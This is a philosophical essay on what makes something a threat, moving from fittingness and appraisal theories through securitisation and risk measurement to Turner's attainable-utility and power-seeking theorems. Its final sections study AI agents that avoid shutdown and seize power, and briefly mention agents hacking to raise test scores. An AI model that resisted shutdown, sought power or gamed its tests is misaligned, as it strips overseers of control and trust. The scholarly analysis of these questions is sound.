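On the corresponding view, a threat is something it is fitting to fear. John McDowell made the best-known claim of this kind in a 1985 essay that compares values with colours. A tomato is red, roughly, because it looks red to people with normal sight in ordinary light. McDowell thought danger is only partly like this, because a dangerous thing is one that *merits* fear, whether or not it causes any.

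What frightens people is not always what merits fear. Many people are frightened of common house spiders, which merit hardly any fear, while carbon monoxide can kill people without frightening them because they can't smell it. Schroeder (2008) writes in *Value and the Right Kind of Reason* that philosophers who explain value through attitudes similarly take "desirable" to mean something like "ought to be desired", not "able to be desired".

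In two papers published in 2000, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson made the standard more precise by separating whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is useful or morally right. A climber on a narrow ledge may have an excellent reason to stay calm, since trembling could make her fall, but the drop is still fearsome. If someone offered you a million pounds to fear a teaspoon, you would have a reason to fear it, but it would still be harmless. Likewise, an executive who says that fear of AI is bad for business has given no evidence about whether the fear fits.

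D'Arms and Jacobson have also written about fears that persist against a person's better judgement. A passenger may be afraid throughout a flight that she knows is very safe. She doesn't believe the plane is dangerous, so being afraid of something must be different from judging it to be a threat.

This explanation seems circular, because it says that danger is what merits fear, and we seem to need the idea of danger to say when fear is merited. McDowell did not think the circle was vicious, because he was not trying to define danger in other terms. He thought that we understand danger and fear together. A more informative standard could be that a person's fear is fitting when its object is likely to harm her or something she cares about.

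The second part of that standard brings in the observer's values. Kimbo's terror at the snake bite is fitting in a way that a stranger's would not be, because the girl is his daughter. But a difference in how much fear is fitting need not mean a difference in whether there is a danger. The stranger can stay fairly calm, but that doesn't entitle them to say the bite is harmless. We can also fear for those who cannot fear for themselves, such as a baby asleep in a room with a leaking boiler. In both cases an adult's fear is fitting because the child is in danger, and the interest account already describes that danger.

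### Appraising a threat against one's own goals

Philosophers who write about merit want to know when fear is correct, whereas the psychologist Richard Lazarus studied how people come to feel it. According to his appraisal theory, a person first evaluates whether a situation matters to her goals and whether it obstructs them. She also evaluates whether she can cope. Fear tends to follow when something she cares about is in danger and she doubts she can do much about it.

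Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, apply this theory to AI. Their example is a person who learns that an AI system will decide whether she gets a loan. She thinks about how likely it is to refuse her and what a refusal would do to her. Fear comes afterwards, if at all, and she probably isn't afraid of the computer itself. Context can change the result, as it does when someone meets a tiger in a zoo rather than in the jungle.

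In an experiment published in 1964, Lazarus and his colleagues showed how much appraisal matters. They showed several groups the same film of a painful initiation rite with different soundtracks, and measured viewers' heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. One soundtrack emphasised the pain and danger, another denied that the boys suffered much, and a third described the rite in the detached manner of an anthropologist. Viewers who heard the denial or the detached commentary showed less stress than those who heard about the pain.

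This is good evidence that people's reactions depend on how they interpret what they see, but it doesn't show that the facts about harm depend on interpretation. The soundtrack that played down the boys' suffering calmed the audience but didn't reduce that suffering.

The loan applicant measures the AI system against her own goals because she is both the judge and the affected party. If she wrongly believes that another bank has already approved her, she may appraise the situation as safe even though her plans are in serious trouble. So Lazarus's theory explains why people differ over what they find threatening, but it fits the interest account at least as well as the observer-relative one.

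### When two people disagree

Suppose Anna dreads human extinction, while Ben would welcome it for the sake of other animals. They agree that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and that other animals would survive. Anna says that AI is a threat, and Ben replies, "No, it isn't."

If Anna and Ben each mean "a threat by my values", both may be right, and Ben's "no" is out of place, as if Anna had said "I'm hungry" and he had replied "No, I'm not." Schroeder makes a sharper version of this objection to the view that "good" works like "I". A man in London can say of a caller, "She speaks truly when she says 'I am in Boston', but I am not in Boston." If "threat" worked the same way, Ben could say, "Anna speaks truly when she says AI is a threat, but AI is not a threat", which sounds like a contradiction to most people.

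One reply is that many of these disagreements are only apparent, because the speakers have different affected parties in mind. Suppose a translator calls AI a threat, meaning that it threatens translators' incomes, and a publisher denies it, meaning that it won't hurt his firm. Once they explain what they mean, each can accept the other's claim. Cullity compares this with two card players facing each other, one of whom says that the draw pile is on the left while the other says it is on the right. Some philosophers think that claims about value are very often relative to something left unstated in this way. *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness* (Coffey 2014) rejects the idea that things are ever "just plain good" and treats goodness as relative to an end.

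The reply works for the translator and the publisher, but it supports the interest account more than the observer-relative one. "A threat to translators' incomes" names what could suffer, and its truth doesn't depend on who says it. Ben, however, already accepts that AI threatens humans. He denies that their extinction would be bad on the whole, and naming humans as the affected party doesn't settle whether he is right. In a similar example from Cullity, people disagree about whether the pleasure that some get from violent pornography is good or bad, and they do not seem to be talking past each other.

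C. L. Stevenson, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, thought that people could disagree without contradicting each other. In one of his examples, two people plan to have dinner together. One suggests a restaurant with music, and the other doesn't want music and suggests somewhere else. They may agree on every fact about both restaurants and still disagree, because they want incompatible things. Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. Anna and Ben clearly disagree in this way, particularly if they are about to vote on whether to restrict AI. Stevenson added that attitudes often depend on beliefs, so new evidence can sometimes end such a disagreement. Ben might change his mind if he learned how many domestic animals would starve without people to feed them.

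For Stevenson, "AI is a threat" would mainly express Anna's opposition to AI and invite others to share it. This explains why she would want Ben to agree. The account is less convincing when the answer has no practical consequences, as when two biologists dispute whether the rise of oxygen was a catastrophe. It is also hard to apply to sentences such as "If AI is a threat, Parliament should act." A person can say this without opposing AI, so "threat" must contribute something other than the speaker's opposition.

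John MacFarlane's relativism about truth, which he developed most fully in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), is meant to preserve the contradiction between Anna and Ben. On a view like his, they are talking about the same claim, which is true as assessed by Anna's values and false as assessed by Ben's. Judged by his own values, then, Ben is correct when he says that she is wrong. MacFarlane pays special attention to when people take back what they said. If you say "I'm hungry" at noon and then eat lunch, you have no reason to withdraw your statement. But suppose a man called rock music a threat to the young in 1958 because he thought children should obey their elders. If he has since given up that belief, he is likely to say that he was wrong, not that rock music was a threat by the values he used to hold.

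The retraction favours MacFarlane over the theory that "threat" works like "I". But it fits the impersonal account just as well, since someone who believes there was a fact about the value of obedience would also take his words back. It is also unclear why Anna should argue with Ben if she accepts that his view is as correct by his values as hers is by her own. MacFarlane has suggested that the point of such arguments may be to make people's attitudes more alike, which is close to Stevenson's view.

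### Disputes that remain

Relativism looks least plausible when the speaker names the affected party. If Vladimir says that the ceiling is no threat to Paul because he wants Paul dead, he is wrong, and MacFarlane's approach gives us no reason to say otherwise. People can still disagree about whether the ceiling threatens Paul, for instance because they disagree about how long it will hold, but that is a factual question that an engineer can help answer.

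More engineering would not settle some other disputes. A widower, for example, might spend his evenings talking to an AI companion and say he has not been so content in years. His daughter might think the companion threatens him because he has stopped seeing his friends. They agree on what he does and how he feels, and he is clearly the one affected, but they disagree about what makes his life go well. If Railton is right about Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craved milk, at least one of them may be mistaken, and neither is right merely because their values differ.

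The same is true of arguments over what counts as an affected party, such as whether reeds or chatbots have interests. Neither Suleyman nor Anthropic treats the question about chatbots as one where both of them can be right, each by their own values.

The observer-relative account is strongest when people agree on the facts about every affected party but disagree about whose losses weigh more. Kimbo and the stranger can accept every fact about the three children, and it seems harsh to insist that one of them is mistaken. The stranger might still say that Kimbo's extra concern for his daughter is understandable, but that her death would be no worse than either of the others. On that view, what each of them should do or feel differs, but how bad each death is doesn't depend on who is judging.

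Anna and Ben have no such difference in position, since both are human and both would die. They disagree about how to weigh the loss of humanity against the gain to other animals, and perhaps also about the people who would never be born, none of whom can be identified. Moore would say that at least one of the two is mistaken. On Smith's theory, whether either is mistaken depends on whether they would still disagree if each were fully informed and had coherent preferences.

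## Threat as something communities construct

Anna and Ben each judge AI by their own values, but people pick up most of their fears from parents, colleagues, newspapers and governments. On the constructivist account, a community makes something a threat by treating it as one, much as people make paper into money by accepting it as payment. A ten-pound note is worth ten pounds even if one shopper thinks it is only paper, and on this account no single person's opinion decides what is a threat either.

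### Birds on a list of risks

In *A relational theory of risk*, Boholm and Corvellec (2011) hold that a risk arises when people connect, in their minds, a "risk object" they regard as dangerous, such as a gun or a new law, with an "object at risk" they value, such as a life or a budget. People also need a causal story about how the first could damage the second.

For Boholm and Corvellec (2015), "relational" means that somebody's interpretation connects a dangerous thing to something it could harm, so *The role of valuation practices for risk identification* describes risk as "observer dependent". The interest account also relates the two things, but it holds that the relation exists whatever anyone thinks, just as chocolate can harm dogs whether or not anyone believes it can.

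They illustrate the theory with a study of Swedish railway planners. From March 2007 until the autumn of 2008, Boholm sat in on all 23 planning meetings for a rural section of a new line between Göteborg and Trollhättan. At an early meeting, about 15 officials and consultants wrote on sticky notes whatever they thought might go wrong. Their notes produced a list of 125 risks, which had shrunk to 86 by May. The planners scored the probability and consequences of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores.

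| Risk | Probability | Consequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or lack of competence | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Too few contractors, leading to high prices | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Loss of public trust in the rail authority | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| An incompetent contractor | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Discovery of a new species of bird or plant | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The planners counted the discovery of a new bird species as a risk because conservation law might then hold up the railway, though most naturalists would be delighted by such a find. Boholm and Corvellec conclude that the planners worked "inside-out", starting from what they valued, chiefly time, cost and quality, and then looking for anything that could damage it. The scoring was also rough. One participant called project planning "a guessing competition", and the project leader later said that risk estimates are very subjective.

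The study is good evidence of how an organisation draws up a list of risks, but weaker evidence that the planners created those risks. They chose to protect the schedule, but they did not control whether a rare bird lived in the poorly surveyed bogs along the route, or what the law would require if it did. Somebody who thought the railway a waste of money could still agree that the bird would delay it. Boholm and Corvellec also require people to show that a risk object "actually has a potential to threaten" what they value. People can fail to show this, in which case they have constructed only a belief in a risk.

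In *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk*, von Scheve and Lange (2023) refine the theory using another of its examples, a railway tunnel through a Swedish ridge. Groundwater leaked in through the tunnel walls, and the engineers saw the water as a threat to the tunnel. Local farmers saw the tunnel as a threat to the harvest, because the leak was drying out their soil. Von Scheve and Lange point out that these interpretations affect what people do, and so create relations between them that do not depend on any observer. Farmers who protest and demand expensive repairs become a risk to the railway company, and the engineers become a risk to the farmers if their work lowers the groundwater further.

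The engineers and the farmers could agree on the facts about the leak, just as a thief and the owner of a lost wallet can agree on the facts about the wallet. But the farmers' protest is a special kind of threat, because they would not protest unless they believed the tunnel was harming them. A bank run is a clearer example. If enough customers believe that a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may fail. The constructivist account is most convincing here, because the shared belief causes the danger. Even so, once customers are queuing to withdraw their money, a manager who thinks the bank is safe is wrong.

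### Security for whom

Political scientists have had a parallel debate about national security. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, distinguished two senses of "security". In the objective sense, a nation is secure if nothing threatens the values it has acquired, such as its independence. In the subjective sense, it is secure if it does not fear an attack on those values.

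Wolfers conceded that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively, but he thought hindsight sometimes shows exactly how far a country misjudged its danger. After the First World War, France asked for extra security guarantees, and other powers suspected it of hysteria. The British were ready to offer only short-term guarantees, but the French expected the danger from Germany to become acute only after about ten years. Germany invaded France in 1940, and Wolfers thought the French had shown more foresight than the British.

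*The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) reworded Wolfers's definition as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". This covers earthquakes, because a building code can make houses less likely to fall down even though it can't make an earthquake less likely. Baldwin thought that anyone who talks about security should be able to say whose security they mean and which values are to be secured. To compare policies, people must also say how much security they want, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. For example, a fence, a dog and a gun may protect you from your neighbours this year, but making friends with them may be better in the long run.

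Baldwin's two questions are who is affected and which interest is at stake, so his analysis is close to the interest account. The questions are useful because political warnings often leave out the answers. During the Cold War, for example, people who spoke of "the Communist threat" often did not say whether they meant an army, an economic rival or a set of ideas, which made it hard to argue sensibly about how large the threat was.

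### Declaring a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde went much further than Wolfers in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They belong to the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who study how politicians turn ordinary problems into matters of security. They call this process securitisation, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Somebody, usually a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as their nation.
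2. The speaker says that the danger justifies extraordinary measures, which may break the normal rules of politics.
3. An audience accepts this.

If the audience is not persuaded, the attempt at securitisation fails and the problem remains an ordinary one. Buzan and his colleagues compare securitisation to making a promise or naming a ship, where "it is the utterance itself that is the act". The theory began late in the Cold War as an attempt to get issues off the security agenda. Its founders had reason to worry about who gains from such declarations, because a leader who persuades people that their survival is at stake can ask for powers they would otherwise refuse.

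The theory helps explain why the attention a danger receives can have little to do with the harm it does. In *The Meaning of 'Security'*, Welch quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who observed in 2006 that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed at least 250,000 people.

But Welch denies that a declaration can create a threat. A judge can sentence a prisoner by saying "I sentence you to life in prison", but saying "It is raining" does not make it rain. Welch thinks warnings about security are like remarks about the weather, because they can be false. In 2003 the Bush administration persuaded many Americans that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were a grave danger, but Iraq had no such weapons.

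A defender of the Copenhagen School can retreat to a more modest claim, that an accepted declaration makes something a *security issue*. This is a political status, like being a national park. A government can make a valley a national park by declaring it one, but it can't create a waterfall there by declaration. Welch complains that the modest claim reduces securitisation to a theory of labelling. That seems right, though he grants that labels can matter a lot. If the Bush administration had called the attacks of 11 September 2001 a crime instead of an act of war, it would have had a weaker case for invading Iraq.

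### A "hoax" and a "national emergency"

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December, Newsweek reported a Senate speech in which Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban.

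Sanders's speech closely fits the Copenhagen School's description of an attempt at securitisation, since he declared an emergency and asked for extraordinary measures. His audience has not accepted it so far, and Congress has not passed a ban. "National emergency" is also a legal term, and under a 1976 law an American president can gain special powers by declaring one. A president's declaration therefore changes something by itself, as a judge's does in passing sentence, while a senator who says the same words can only try to persuade people.

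Trump's "hoax" remark, by contrast, was an attempt to keep fears of extinction from being taken seriously. Three weeks later, his task force made AI a matter for the country's most senior intelligence official. Baldwin's questions show why he may not have contradicted himself. The remark was about the survival of humanity, while a director of national intelligence is mainly concerned with dangers to the United States.

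AI's political standing changed during those three weeks, but neither announcement changed what AI systems could do to anybody. If declarations created threats, we would have to ask which day in autumn AI became a threat, and whether it stopped being one for people who believed the president in September. The word "hoax" is also a claim about the facts. If the fears are well founded, people who accept that claim are in as much danger as everyone else and less likely to prepare for it.

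### What surveys of fear measure

Constructivists can also appeal to evidence that people's values and social position predict what they fear. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated 25 health and environmental hazards. White men saw less risk than white women and people of other races, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks as extremely low. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents. One suggested explanation is that white men had more control over dangerous technologies and gained more from them.

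The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that a society's institutions direct its members' attention to some dangers and away from others. Von Scheve and Lange note that surveys found only weak support for the links this theory predicted between types of institution and perceived risk. Dan Kahan and his colleagues had more success with what they call cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of their group. In a 2007 study of about 1,800 Americans, they found that scepticism about environmental risks was concentrated among white men who favoured social hierarchy and individualism. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 people, Kahan and colleagues found that people with opposing values disagreed more about climate change if they scored well on tests of science and numeracy than if they scored badly.

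Surveys about AI have also found large gaps between groups. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of 5,410 American adults. Among the experts, 63% of men expected this, compared with 36% of women. General concern, however, hardly differed by political party. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

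Each of these surveys measures what people think. Kahan's results show that people's values affect their beliefs about the climate, but they give no reason to think that the climate itself depends on those values. Lazarus's experiment with film soundtracks had the same limit.

Some of the gaps may even come from real differences in danger. Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada for a 2026 study. They suggest that women are warier of AI partly because it puts their jobs more at risk. If they are right, AI is a greater threat to the average woman's income than to the average man's. This is consistent with the interest account, on which threats vary with the affected party.

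Pew's question about the United States names the same affected party for everyone, but it combines a forecast with a value judgement. Two people could both expect AI to replace most office workers by 2045, but only one might call this positive, because she thinks people work too much. A pollster could separate the forecast from the judgement by first asking how likely AI is to replace most office workers, and then how good or bad that would be. Differences in answers to the second question would be better evidence about people's values, though they still wouldn't show that each person's answer was right by their own values.

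The wording of a question can also change people's choices without changing the danger or their values. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) describes an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read survival rates for each treatment over several periods, such as 68% of surgery patients being alive after a year. Others read the same statistics as death rates, such as 32% of surgery patients having died after a year. The share of people choosing radiation was 44% with one wording and 18% with the other, and doctors were as easily swayed as everyone else.

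### When a whole community is wrong

British factory inspectors began to report in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and the government first regulated the dust in 1931. Factories had already been using asbestos for about two decades by 1898, and the dust was scarring workers' lungs before anyone worried about it. If a community makes something a threat by treating it as one, asbestos did not yet threaten those workers. This objection from error is the most serious problem for the constructivist account, because the inspectors seem to have discovered a threat that already existed.

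Communities can make the opposite mistake too. In 1692 the authorities in Salem, Massachusetts, hanged 19 people for witchcraft. Many of their neighbours believed that witches were attacking the village, and the courts and churches treated the attacks as real. This didn't make anyone a witch, but it put anyone accused of being one in mortal danger. The case partly supports the constructivist, since that danger came entirely from what other people believed and did. But to describe what went wrong, we have to say that the accused were in danger and that the village wasn't in danger from them.

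Welch finds both kinds of mistake in modern politics. The Bush administration convinced its audience of a threat that didn't exist, and Winston Churchill failed to persuade people that Hitler was a threat. In 1912, a science journalist calculated that burning coal at the rate of the time would double the carbon dioxide in the air in about 200 years, and thought this might well affect the climate. Welch says people took almost another century to treat climate change as a security problem.

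A constructivist could reply that today's community can apply its own standards to the past, and so make it true that asbestos threatened Victorian workers. But this implies that whether asbestos threatened a worker who died in 1890 depends on what people came to believe long afterwards. It also gives a strange account of how we might be mistaken now. When we wonder whether some new plastic is harming us, we want to know what it is doing to our bodies, not what our grandchildren will say about it.

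Kunreuther and Slovic offer a better reply. They write that dangers are real, but that people invented the concept of risk to cope with them, so there is no such thing as "real risk". They can therefore say that asbestos was dangerous all along. But their reply changes the subject, because a theory about how people describe and measure dangers can be true even if no community has ever created a danger by describing it. The objection succeeds for threats in the sense of standing dangers, except where people's beliefs help cause the danger, as in a bank run or a witch trial.

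### Emergency powers

A mistake about whether a threat is real can do serious harm when a government wants to suspend the usual rules. Floyd (2019), in *Just Initiation of Securitization*, argues that only an objective existential threat permits exceptional measures. She bases her theory on the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when a country may go to war. For example, she thinks emergency measures can be justified when people face a highly lethal infectious disease that is spreading widely.

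In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd sets out five conditions for starting such measures. A danger must be likely enough to destroy something or change its essential character. The thing in danger must deserve protection, which depends on whether it meets basic human needs. Those who take the measures must sincerely intend to protect it. The measures must be likely to do more good than harm, and they must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. For Floyd, meeting all five conditions only permits a government to act. She thinks it has a duty to act once ordinary politics has failed to deal with the threat.

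McDonald (2020), in a review of Floyd's *The Morality of Security*, predicts that her insistence on objective threats will trouble many scholars of securitisation. They developed their theory to explain how politics gives security its meaning, and they did not want an academic to decide which threats are real. Floyd replies that scholars can study how leaders construct threats without denying that some threats exist. She also partly agrees with the Copenhagen School, because she thinks a real threat becomes a matter of *security* only when somebody treats it as one.

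The criminologist Ian Loader gives her some unexpected support. He compares securitisation with moral panic, sociologists' term for exaggerated public alarm, often about crime. Scholars who study either one usually imply that people have overreacted, but they seldom explain how they know. To show that a reaction is out of proportion, they need to estimate how big the danger is. So critics who accuse politicians of inventing threats rely on the idea of a real threat as much as the politicians do.

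On Floyd's theory, before extraordinary measures against AI were just, Sanders would need evidence that AI is likely enough to destroy something worth protecting and that the measures would work better than ordinary regulation. Voters' agreement would not be enough. Trump's success in persuading people that the danger was a hoax would not count as evidence against Sanders's case.

Floyd's conditions also include a value judgement. She holds that human beings have value in themselves, while ecosystems and other species deserve this kind of protection only if enough people need them. Ben, who would welcome human extinction for the sake of other animals, would reject that condition even if he agreed with her on all the facts. So anyone who requires threats to be real still has to decide whose losses count.

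### Deaths in coal mines

Hansson's conclusion that risk is both fact-laden and value-laden fits this mixture. He thinks the real task is to work out which parts of a statement about risk are factual, which are value judgements, and how they combine.

Kunreuther and Slovic illustrate this with an example from the history of coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per worker. The invented figures below show how both can be true of a mine that replaces most of its workers with machines.

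| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Coal produced (tons) | 10 million | 12 million |
| Deaths in a year | 20 | 9 |
| Deaths per million tons | 2 | 0.75 |
| Deaths per 1,000 workers | 2 | 2.25 |

A minister who needs a fixed amount of coal for the country may care most about deaths per ton. A union leader will probably care more about deaths per worker, because it measures how dangerous the members' jobs are. Both figures can be correct, and choosing between them is a value judgement. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude from cases like this that the public should help decide how officials measure risk, and not just hear the results.

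That conclusion seems sensible, and it does not imply that the risks are subjective. The minister can calculate the union's figure and agree that it is correct. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, argues that we should keep objectivity as an ideal even though people can describe any risk in several ways, and values and emotions affect the description. She draws on feminist philosophers whose conception of objectivity takes context into account and allows analysts to have values. In the mining example, an analyst could meet such a standard by publishing both figures and saying whose safety each one measures.

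## Whether some dangers threaten almost every possible goal

The minister and the union leader want different figures for mining deaths because they care about different things. If an asteroid were heading for the coalfield, that difference would hardly matter, because both would lose nearly everything they care about. So would a birdwatcher or a property developer. If a danger harms almost anyone who has any goal, people may be able to agree that it is a threat without sharing values. It may then make little practical difference which account of threat is right.

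### What an agent could still achieve

A traffic jam can be a disaster for someone on the way to a job interview, while people at home don't care about it. In *Deducing Impact*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2019) uses examples like this to argue that an event matters to an agent when it changes how well the agent could achieve its goals. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, so people, trout and robots can all be agents.

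Turner's name for this quantity is attainable utility. It is the success an agent could expect if it followed the best plan open to it:

AU(goal, situation) = the highest E(success at the goal) that any available plan offers

Suppose a robot's goal is to build red cubes. It can order plastic, which gives it an 80% chance of building 100 cubes and a 20% chance of building none, or it can dig clay, which guarantees 50 cubes. Ordering plastic gives an expected 80 cubes, so the robot's attainable utility is 80. If the plastics factory burns down, its attainable utility falls to 50, because it can still dig clay.

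If we replace welfare with attainable utility in the interest account's formula, the fire is a threat of 30 to the robot. But an agent's goals can conflict with its welfare. Colton's smoker wants a match, though her life may go better if she can't find one. So attainable utility measures threats to an agent's goals, and the robot can have a high or low score without having any interests.

An agent's location matters too. Turner imagines the sun exploding, which would be a disaster for almost any agent on Earth, whatever it valued, but might not affect an alien in a distant star system. He adds that impact is relative to expectations. If we had all grown up expecting the explosion, learning that it wasn't coming would affect us more than the explosion being confirmed.

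### Two kinds of catastrophe

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), posted under the name TurnTrout, Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe does this to a great many agents with different goals, while a value-specific catastrophe does it only to agents with particular goals. Almost anything could be a value-specific catastrophe for some conceivable agent. For example, tying a shoe would be a catastrophe for an agent that valued only worlds in which nobody had ever tied one.

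The invented figures below give the attainable utility of three agents, on a scale from 0 to 100, now and after three different events.

| Agent | Now | An asteroid hits the Earth | A spill poisons the trout's river | All red pigment disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mother who wants her children to live well | 80 | 2 | 78 | 79 |
| A trout that tries to stay alive | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A robot that builds red cubes | 80 | 1 | 80 | 0 |

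The spill is a catastrophe for the trout, and the loss of pigment is one for the robot. But the asteroid is a catastrophe for the mother, the trout and the robot, because all three need a habitable planet, though they have almost nothing else in common.

"Objective" can mislead here, because it means that many agents share the loss, not that the loss exists apart from them. It is just as much a fact that the spill ruins the trout's prospects as that the asteroid ruins everyone's. Cyanide poisons nearly every animal and chocolate poisons far fewer, but each is poisonous only in relation to the animals it can harm. Similarly, if the table had no rows, the asteroid would lower no one's prospects.

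TurnTrout allows that the agents need not be present. Breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there, even if the tank is empty. In this sense, an asteroid could cause an objective catastrophe on an uninhabited planet by making it useless to anyone who might have lived there. This makes an objective catastrophe similar to a hazard, like the drum of solvent in the desert, which could hurt people if any came near. Moore's claim is still different, because he thought the beautiful world was worth having even if nobody could ever live in it.

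### Why most goals might call for power

An asteroid strike would interfere with almost any goal. Many people who study AI have a different worry, that almost any goal would lead a sufficiently capable AI to harm us.

The worry begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals call for the same means. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that an intelligent agent would usually have reason to stay in operation, keep its goals, improve its abilities and gather resources, whatever its final goal. Bostrom also assumed that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, which some philosophers dispute. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had imagined a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It might turn the whole planet, including the people, into computers to help.

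Turner connects this idea with attainable utility. A goal is unaligned if the best way to pursue it is not what we want. Turner conjectures that the best plans for unaligned goals tend to be catastrophic, because an agent can achieve more by taking power. He bases this on the claims that people can still get much of what they want as long as they control the future, and that an agent would realistically have reason to take that control away only to use it for its own goal.

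He illustrates the conflict with an ogre and a giant who both seek power. Their goals are of exactly the same kind, but that doesn't make them allies, because they can't both be king. Likewise, two people don't become allies because each wants to drink all the coffee.

Some goals are exceptions. An AI whose goal was to do nothing would be unaligned but harmless in most circumstances, and an AI that wanted people to suffer would be dangerous even if it had no use for power.

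In a comment on the post, Joe Collman pointed out that the conjecture is ambiguous. People suddenly placed on the moon would tend to die for lack of oxygen, but that doesn't mean they would survive if they had some. Similarly, the conjecture could mean that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, or only that when one does, power-seeking is usually the reason. Collman took Turner to mean the weaker claim, which explains how a catastrophe would happen but gives no reason to expect one.

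### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) gave part of the argument a mathematical form. It studies an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. For example, a robot might be able to settle permanently in the kitchen, the study or the garden, or switch itself off for good. It acts to get the highest average reward over a very long time, so only its final state matters. If its rewards are 10 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the three rooms, it will switch itself off.

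There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four places. In 18 of them the largest reward is in a room, so the robot does best to keep running. In the other six, the largest reward is for being off. The same split holds for any four different rewards. In this sense, "most" sets of rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the shuffles favour it in environments of this kind. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this minimum to three quarters for an environment with four places to settle, as in the example. The tendency grows with the number of places. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make it best for the video game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

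The 2021 paper also defines power, roughly as an agent's average attainable utility over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and E averages over possible sets of rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

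Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off for good gets whatever reward that state offers, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two rooms, it will pick the better one, and its power is 2/3. With three rooms, its power is 3/4.

Moving to the state with more power isn't always an agent's best move. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3. The first is the best move with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most sets of rewards.

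The proofs assume that the agent sees its whole environment and always acts optimally. Neither is true of most real tasks, and Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases, and they conjecture that very far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others. But they say they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense tends to disempower others.

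### From useful to likely

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. He illustrates the distinction with his own case. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks that arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, while the theorems mostly support the first. In the theorems' sense of power, even an agent that wanted to save the whales would have more power if it were better placed to save them.

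Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would prefer to rob her if we swapped the values he gives to those outcomes, but he was never close to having those swapped values. Listing more crimes he could commit would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, we can't infer much about what a typist will type from the fact that most strings of ten letters are gibberish.

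Thorstad illustrates the problem with a trick he calls Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the robot's single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the robot does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most sets of rewards favour going to Dreamland. So either we have an easy way to keep AI harmless, or a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same and care about them no more than about a single off state. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but that answer implies that counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

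His positive evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows the model understood the question, but that understanding may not prevent harmful behaviour. The agents in Suleyman's account, which organised a hacking attack to improve their test scores, may well have been able to explain why hacking is wrong.

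Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia has to choose between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. If her only desire is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, taking over the world would delay her.

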